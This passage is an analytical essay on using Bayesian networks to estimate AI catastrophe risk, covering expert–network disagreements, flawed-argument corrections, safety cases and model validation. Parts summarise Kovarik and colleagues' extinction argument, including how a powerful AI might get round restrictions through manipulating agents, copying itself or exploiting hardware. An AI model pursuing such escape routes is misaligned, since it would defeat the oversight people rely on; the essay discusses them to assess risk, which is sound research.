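The experiments support networks most strongly as a way to combine probabilities that people already have. Using networks this way would help with some of the mistakes in existing work on AI risk. For example, AMTAIR's network of Carlsmith's argument had catastrophe labeled at 5%, although the network's tables implied 11%. Software such as BARD calculates this figure from the tables, so the contradiction would have been visible immediately.

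The software would not have caught the mistake in Pilditch's AGI example, where the new probabilities contradicted an old one, because both calculations were correct. Pilditch is an expert on such models and co-authored the London experiment, so a few hours of training will not reliably protect other people from similar errors.

The volunteers also had an easier task than an AI expert would, because they were given every relevant fact and the answer followed from the text. An AI expert has to decide what is relevant and may need help expressing it. *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* notes that specialists usually have no experience with networks and need to work with an expert modeller, who then also influences the result.

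The Simonshaven murder case is a better guide to what happens when the numbers are matters of opinion. The network showed how much each piece of evidence changed the answer, but a different team might have reached a different answer. Even so, the analysts knew far more about the case than anyone does about AI catastrophe. They had witnesses, forensic tests and statistics on past murders, and there were only two main suspects.

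Researchers could run a more relevant experiment with questions about AI that will have answers within a year or two, such as whether a certain kind of accident will happen or whether a government will pass a certain law. They could randomly assign forecasters to give an overall estimate, a chain of stages or a network, and later score all the forecasts against what happened. Every group would need the same amount of time and training, because building a network makes people think about a question for longer, and that alone might improve their answers. The forecasters would also have to supply their own probabilities, which the BARD teams never had to do.

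## When the network and the expert disagree

Suppose an expert gives an overall estimate of 20% for the probability of catastrophe, then helps to turn their own argument into a network, accepts every table in it and gets 5%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had a similar discrepancy as a group. Their overall estimate was about five times the product of their median answers.

### What the conflict proves

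A network's arrows and tables fix the marginal probability of every node, so anyone who accepts them all is committed to the 5%. Holding on to the 20% as well is a contradiction, and in principle it could lose that person money. Suppose the event is a company's bankruptcy. Someone with both beliefs would pay up to $20 for a ticket worth $100 if the company fails. Going by the network, they would also sell, for anything over $5, a set of smaller bets that together pay out exactly what the ticket does. Anyone who took the other side of both deals could make nearly $15 whatever happened to the company.

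The betting argument applies equally to an expert whose 20% is right and whose tables are wrong. Probability theory only requires that a set of probabilities be consistent with each other, and many different sets are. The expert can lower the overall estimate to 5%, change the network until it gives 20%, or choose a figure in between and adjust both.

One way to choose between them is to work out which changes would raise the network's result to 20%. Suppose the network has three stages in a chain, with conditional probabilities of 50, 25 and 40%, which multiply to 5%. If the expert underestimated all three by the same factor, they should be about 79, 40 and 63%. If the stages are right but the network omits a separate, independent route to catastrophe, the probability of that route would have to be about 16%, since 1 − 0.95 × 0.84 is about 0.20. The expert may recognise one of these changes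 as something they believed all along, in which case the network was wrong. If all the changes look implausible, the 20% is harder to defend.

An expert who reached the 20% by thinking about the same three stages has probably combined them less accurately than the network does. But the estimate may also reflect factors that have no node in the network, such as distrust of companies' promises, and replacing it with 5% would throw that evidence away.

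Combining the network's number with the expert's overall estimate is hard to justify. Their simple average is 12.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 10.3%. A statistician would normally give more weight to the more reliable number. If the network's typical error, measured on the logarithm of the odds, is twice that of the overall estimate, the estimate should get four times the weight, and the combined figure is 15.5%. But that calculation assumes the errors are independent, and one person supplied both numbers. There is also no record of past catastrophes from which to measure the errors.

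### What a simple model cannot show

Some critics would distrust the 5% even if every probability in the tables were the expert's considered view. Whether advanced AI turns out badly may depend on what engineers feel free to report to their managers, how officials behave under pressure, and events that nobody has imagined. A modeller can add a node called "safety culture is strong", but this reduces the habits of thousands of people to one true-or-false claim. Accidents and regulation affect each other, and such loops are also awkward to include. Unimagined events can only go into a node for "something else", whose probability is a guess. If the outcome mostly depends on such things, more careful work on the other nodes will hardly improve the estimate.

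Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, raise the more basic problem that a model simple enough to analyse may be unable to show the danger at all. They consider the claim that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They take no position on whether the claim is true, but ask what a formal model would need to contain before anyone could use it to evaluate an argument for the claim.

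Their illustration is a rocket pointed straight at the Moon. A critic objects that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. In a model where the Moon stands still, the rocket hits it, however careful the calculation. To help settle this dispute, a model must include the Moon's motion, though it can be wrong about many other things.

They then go through one argument for extinction in the same way.

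| Step in the argument | What a model needs before anyone can use it to test the step |
|---|---|
| People cannot specify exactly what they value | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" made up of simpler parts (a game with one button for "help" and one for "harm" fails) |
| An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings | A world in which an AI can alter or dismantle almost anything |
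| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction |
| A powerful enough AI can get round any restriction | At least one way to do so, such as other agents to manipulate, the ability to copy itself, or restrictions that are themselves part of the world |

The modeller must also have tried to make the model reasonably realistic. A rigorous proof requires a model simple enough for an outstanding team of experts to find the AI's near-optimal strategy and prove it is near-optimal. Some versions of poker are that simple, but they don't let a player take apart its surroundings for resources. The real world meets all the other conditions but is far too complicated to solve. Each condition seems to add complexity, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that met them all would be extremely hard to analyse. Experiments might require building the dangerous AI.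 They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists.

This is a suspicion, since they do not prove that the conditions rule out a solvable model. The conditions also concern models of an AI acting in a world, and a Bayesian network is not such a model. A person chooses the probability for a node such as "the AI escapes control", and the arithmetic works equally well with 1% or 90%, so a network can show a high risk if someone enters high probabilities.

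The criticism still applies in another form, because nobody can use the network to find out whether the AI would escape. An expert may have spent years thinking about how a capable system could get round its restrictions, but the network reduces all of that thinking to a few probabilities in a table. If those probabilities are wrong, nothing else in the network will reveal the error.

Kovarik and colleagues allow that people might split the question into independent sub-problems and study each with a manageable model. A network is a natural way to organise this work, with security tests informing one node and economic research another. But an AI trying to escape might combine persuasion, copies of itself and weaknesses in hardware, and studying each alone could miss the danger. Their claim is about unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer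 the expert's 20% to the network's 5%.

### Simplifications inside the expert's head

Meyer's thesis on AMTAIR responds to the charge of oversimplification. An expert who rejects the network still reasons from a simplified picture, because nobody can keep every institution and culture in mind. Other people can criticise and correct the simplifications in a network because they are visible, unlike those in a mental model. Meyer adds that climate models also began simple and gained detail over time.

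The reply works against a critic who demands a complete model, since the critic doesn't have one either, but it doesn't show that the network's simplifications do less damage. An expert who reads about a new kind of accident can take it into account without first deciding where it belongs in a diagram. The experiment with the car that would not start also showed that omissions from a network are easier to overlook than Meyer suggests.

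Meyer also claims that early results suggest formal models do better than intuition at assessing complex risks. The thesis reports no experiment that compares the two, and the same chapter leaves empirical validation to future work. The BARD experiments do not provide the missing evidence, because the problem texts gave participants the relevant facts and probabilities.

A translation can also lose tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) that many of his rules of thumb come from personal experiences that he finds hard to examine and harder to share. He has also seen intelligent people give a single, rather unconvincing reason for a belief, and suspected that they were weighing many considerations they could not list. A translator who puts only the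 stated reason into a network will record the expert's words accurately but leave out most of the expert's grounds for the belief.

The unexplained part of the 20% could just as easily be a prejudice. Intuitions are most trustworthy where experience has corrected them, as when a doctor sees which patients recover. Nobody's intuitions about AI takeover have been corrected in this way. But someone who has inspected factories for twenty years may be good at sensing when a company will ignore a warning, and that skill bears on one part of the argument. The modeller should therefore ask what the expert is uneasy about. Unease about how companies treat warnings is a good reason to revise the node that covers it, while a general feeling that 5% is too low gives the modeller much less guidance on what to change.

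### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest a way to use a calculation without trusting it completely. When scientists calculate the probability of a catastrophe X, the result is really the probability of X if their argument A is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the expert thinks there is a 70% chance that the network is sound, and puts the risk at 5% if it is sound and 20% if it is flawed. The expert's overall estimate is then 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 9.5%. Almost two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the network is flawed.

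Ord and colleagues considered much smaller risks. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They applied this reasoning to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in this debate, and concludes that the chance of a flaw in the safety assessment must account for most of any risk. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example would still give a probability of one in a million.

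These results for the 5% network show that the correction is unlikely to be tiny when a network is full of guesses about an unprecedented event. Ord and colleagues expected a tiny correction for moderate risks, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%, and that is true when serious flaws are rare.

| Chance that the network is sound | Result if the risk is 1% when it is flawed | Result if the risk is 20% when it is flawed | Result if the risk is 50% when it is flawed |
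|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| 70% | 3.8% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 40% | 2.6% | 14.0% | 32.0% |

Allowing for a flaw in the network can also lower the estimate, as it does when the risk is only 1% if the network is flawed. When a report puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher, so allowing for a flaw raises the estimate.

To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model derived from the theory, and the calculations. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. In a network of AI risk, the theory might be that capable systems pursue objectives, and the model would be the nodes, arrows and tables. Suppose the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model has an 80% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculations then have a 97% chance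 of being correct. The chance that the argument is sound is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.97, or about 70%. Calculations are the easiest part to check, yet Ord and colleagues cite a study that found flaws in roughly 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. AMTAIR's mislabelled network of Carlsmith's argument is an example from AI risk.

The formula can also reconcile the expert's original 5% and 20%, if the 5% holds only when the network is sound and the 20% also allows for the chance that it is flawed. But with a 70% chance that the network is sound, the risk if it is flawed has to be (0.20 − 0.035) ÷ 0.30 = 55%. An expert who finds that far too high must either lower the 20% or trust the network less. If the chance that the network is sound were only 20%, the risk if it is flawed would need to be about 24%.

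Using the overall estimate as the risk if the network is flawed would double-count the cases in which the network is right, because the overall estimate already includes them. The 20% in the 9.5% calculation has to be a separate estimate of the risk if the network is flawed, which is hard to make without knowing what the flaw is. It could be one poor number or the omission of the main danger.

A second argument can make the estimate depend less on this guess. If two arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, there is a 9% chance that both are flawed. If the risk is 5% when at least one is sound and 20% when both are flawed, the overall risk is about 6.4%. Two networks built from the same essays would help much less, because they would probably share their worst flaws.

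### Sequence and cluster thinking

Karnofsky is wary of corrections like this one, since the correcting numbers are also guesses. He calls the usual approach sequence thinking, in which a person builds one model, makes a best guess about each part and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, the person looks at a decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of any uncertain one, however extreme its conclusion. A Bayesian network is a tool for sequence thinking, and so is the formula for flawed arguments, because it turns doubt about the model into another number in the calculation.

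His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker might cut the estimated value of the research by 95% because it is speculative, make several more large cuts, and still rank the research first because the starting figure was so large. A cluster thinker would count that calculation as one point in favour of the research, then weigh it against the vaccine charity's stronger organisation and the better record of charities like it. The cluster thinker would give a doubtful claim that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another no more weight than a doubtful claim that it is ten times as promising.

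A cluster thinker deciding whether to support an AI safety rule might consider the network, the expert's overall judgement, other forecasters' estimates and the record of past predictions of doom. If the rule imposed little burden and most of these gave reason to support it, the cluster thinker could do so without choosing between 5% and 20%. Karnofsky claims that this approach produces better decisions, which don't require a definite belief about the probability.

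One of his reasons is that a single missing or badly estimated number can ruin a long calculation. He also points out that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and do not let an extreme one dominate. He gives the example of a drunk person who thinks of a clever argument for jumping from a height. A firm limit on how much any strange argument can count would help, but adjusting the argument's numbers would do little, because the person would adjust them with the same impaired judgement.

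Such a limit has a drawback when the danger is unusual. Karnofsky expects a cluster thinker to demand stronger support for more unusual conclusions, and any forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe is unusual. In the same GiveWell essay, he admits that he at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including some views on global catastrophic risks, because they looked like naive chains of logic and he underestimated how much work lay behind them. He also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and lets other people criticise the steps.

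He investigates with sequence thinking and usually makes the final choice with cluster thinking. That seems a sensible way to treat a network that disagrees with its author, but it hides part of the argument, so two people who weigh their perspectives privately may struggle to find out why they decide differently.

### Confidence in safety cases

Safety engineers have long had to decide how far to trust an argument. In several industries, including offshore oil and railways in Britain, operators write a safety case, which combines evidence such as test reports with a structured argument that a system is safe. An assessor then decides whether the argument is good enough. Some researchers have proposed calculating how much confidence the argument deserves, often with Bayesian networks.

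Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve such techniques for NASA, five of which used Bayesian networks. They changed some of the inputs in the inventors' own examples to look for implausible results, and found them for nine of the techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that did not suit the test.

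One counterexample concerns a system that is safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list and the list is complete. Given 85% confidence that the list is complete, the method, which uses a standard Bayesian network pattern, gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list to 0.01%, meaning the engineers had almost certainly missed a hazard, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

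Methods that average their inputs have a different weakness, because the result depends on how many claims the argument is split into. Two supporting claims with confidences of 95% and 50% average to 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. A single very weak claim can also have little effect on the average when there are nineteen strong ones, even if safety depends on the weak one.

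Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods worked in practice. Most of the methods' inventors had offered an example that gave a plausible answer. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and another had asked 21 safety experts for their opinions.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, respond to these counterexamples with a new method. They no longer recommend their two earlier rules, multiplying the confidences of the supporting claims or adding up the doubts about them, for general use. For twenty claims at 95% each, those rules give 36% and zero confidence. In the new method, people first challenge the argument and check that it is logically sound, and they calculate confidence only if it passes. An argument that relied on a list with 0.01% confidence would fail at once. For the original list, Bloomfield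 and Rushby multiply 90% confidence that engineers eliminated the listed hazards by 85% confidence in the list, which gives 76.5%. They call the splitting example contrived because smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence.

They still recommend Bayesian networks where supporting claims depend on one another, but they insist that a person build each network for the case at hand. The structured argument does not record those dependencies, so a program cannot derive them from it. Automatic extraction of AI risk arguments could face the same problem, although an essay may mention some dependencies that a safety case would leave out.

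The new method avoids the known counterexamples, but its numbers may still be inaccurate. It would also be hard to apply to advanced AI. Bloomfield and Rushby want an argument so secure that no credible new information would change the verdict. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no complete blueprint of how their systems work, because training determines the internal structure. New discoveries about a system's inner workings could overturn most arguments that it is safe, so an honest assessor would often have to stop before calculating anything.

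A safety case for AI would not replace a risk model either. It is not normally meant to cover every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is, so Touzet and colleagues recommend using risk models as evidence within safety cases. They also found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine estimated probabilities with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. A fixed requirement is useful when a network and an expert disagree, because a ban on releasing systems that can escape the developer's control would apply whether the estimated risk was 5% or 20%. But showing that a system meets the requirement would be difficult, because its developers do not fully understand it.

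### Checking a model without outcomes

Modelers usually test a risk model by comparing its predictions with events, as insurers can do with floods. No AI catastrophe has happened that could serve as a comparison, and the models are meant to help prevent one. Jackson and colleagues discussed this problem with 22 experts at a workshop. The participants did not solve it, but they suggested some partial checks.

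Modellers can check whether the ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking suggests that the model is coherent, although a network that omits the main danger could easily pass this test. Modellers can also test individual parts of the network against experimental results. In one kind of trial, novices attempt a hacking challenge with the help of an AI system, and researchers measure how much it improves their results. Modellers can then compare this improvement with the corresponding entries in the network. They can also keep a list of assumptions, with the evidence for each, and revise the model when a new AI system or incident undermines one.

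An expert has no reason to defer to a network just because it is large. Many participants doubted that more detailed models would be better. With sparse or biased data, extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy, and the result may depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. The number of possible relationships also grows quickly. Five inputs form 10 pairs, ten form 45, and the 23 nodes in AMTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument form 253. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, even though an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at the others.

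The workshop also produced an explanation for many disagreements between networks and experts. No model covers every scenario, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates may be lower bounds. If the 5% covers only the routes in the diagram and the 20% covers every route, both could be right. The network would still be useful for comparing safeguards, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a system safe, which requires an upper bound.

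The participants expected the field to need several models, partly because different decisions call for different kinds of model. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well in the past. Nobody can calculate such weights for AI catastrophes, so any average would rest on somebody's judgement of which model is best. Comparing the models is still worthwhile, because agreement is reassuring if they do not share their main assumptions, and disagreement can show which assumption needs more research.

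Two networks can also favour the same policy while giving different estimates of the risk. Suppose the expert keeps the original network, which gives a 5% risk of catastrophe, and builds a second with an extra route to catastrophe, which gives 20%. Compulsory safety tests would reduce the risk to 3% in the original and 11% in the second, while better monitoring would reduce it to 4% and 16%. A government that can fund only one of these measures should choose the tests under either network. If it is deciding whether to halt development altogether, it may have to find out whether the extra route is real.
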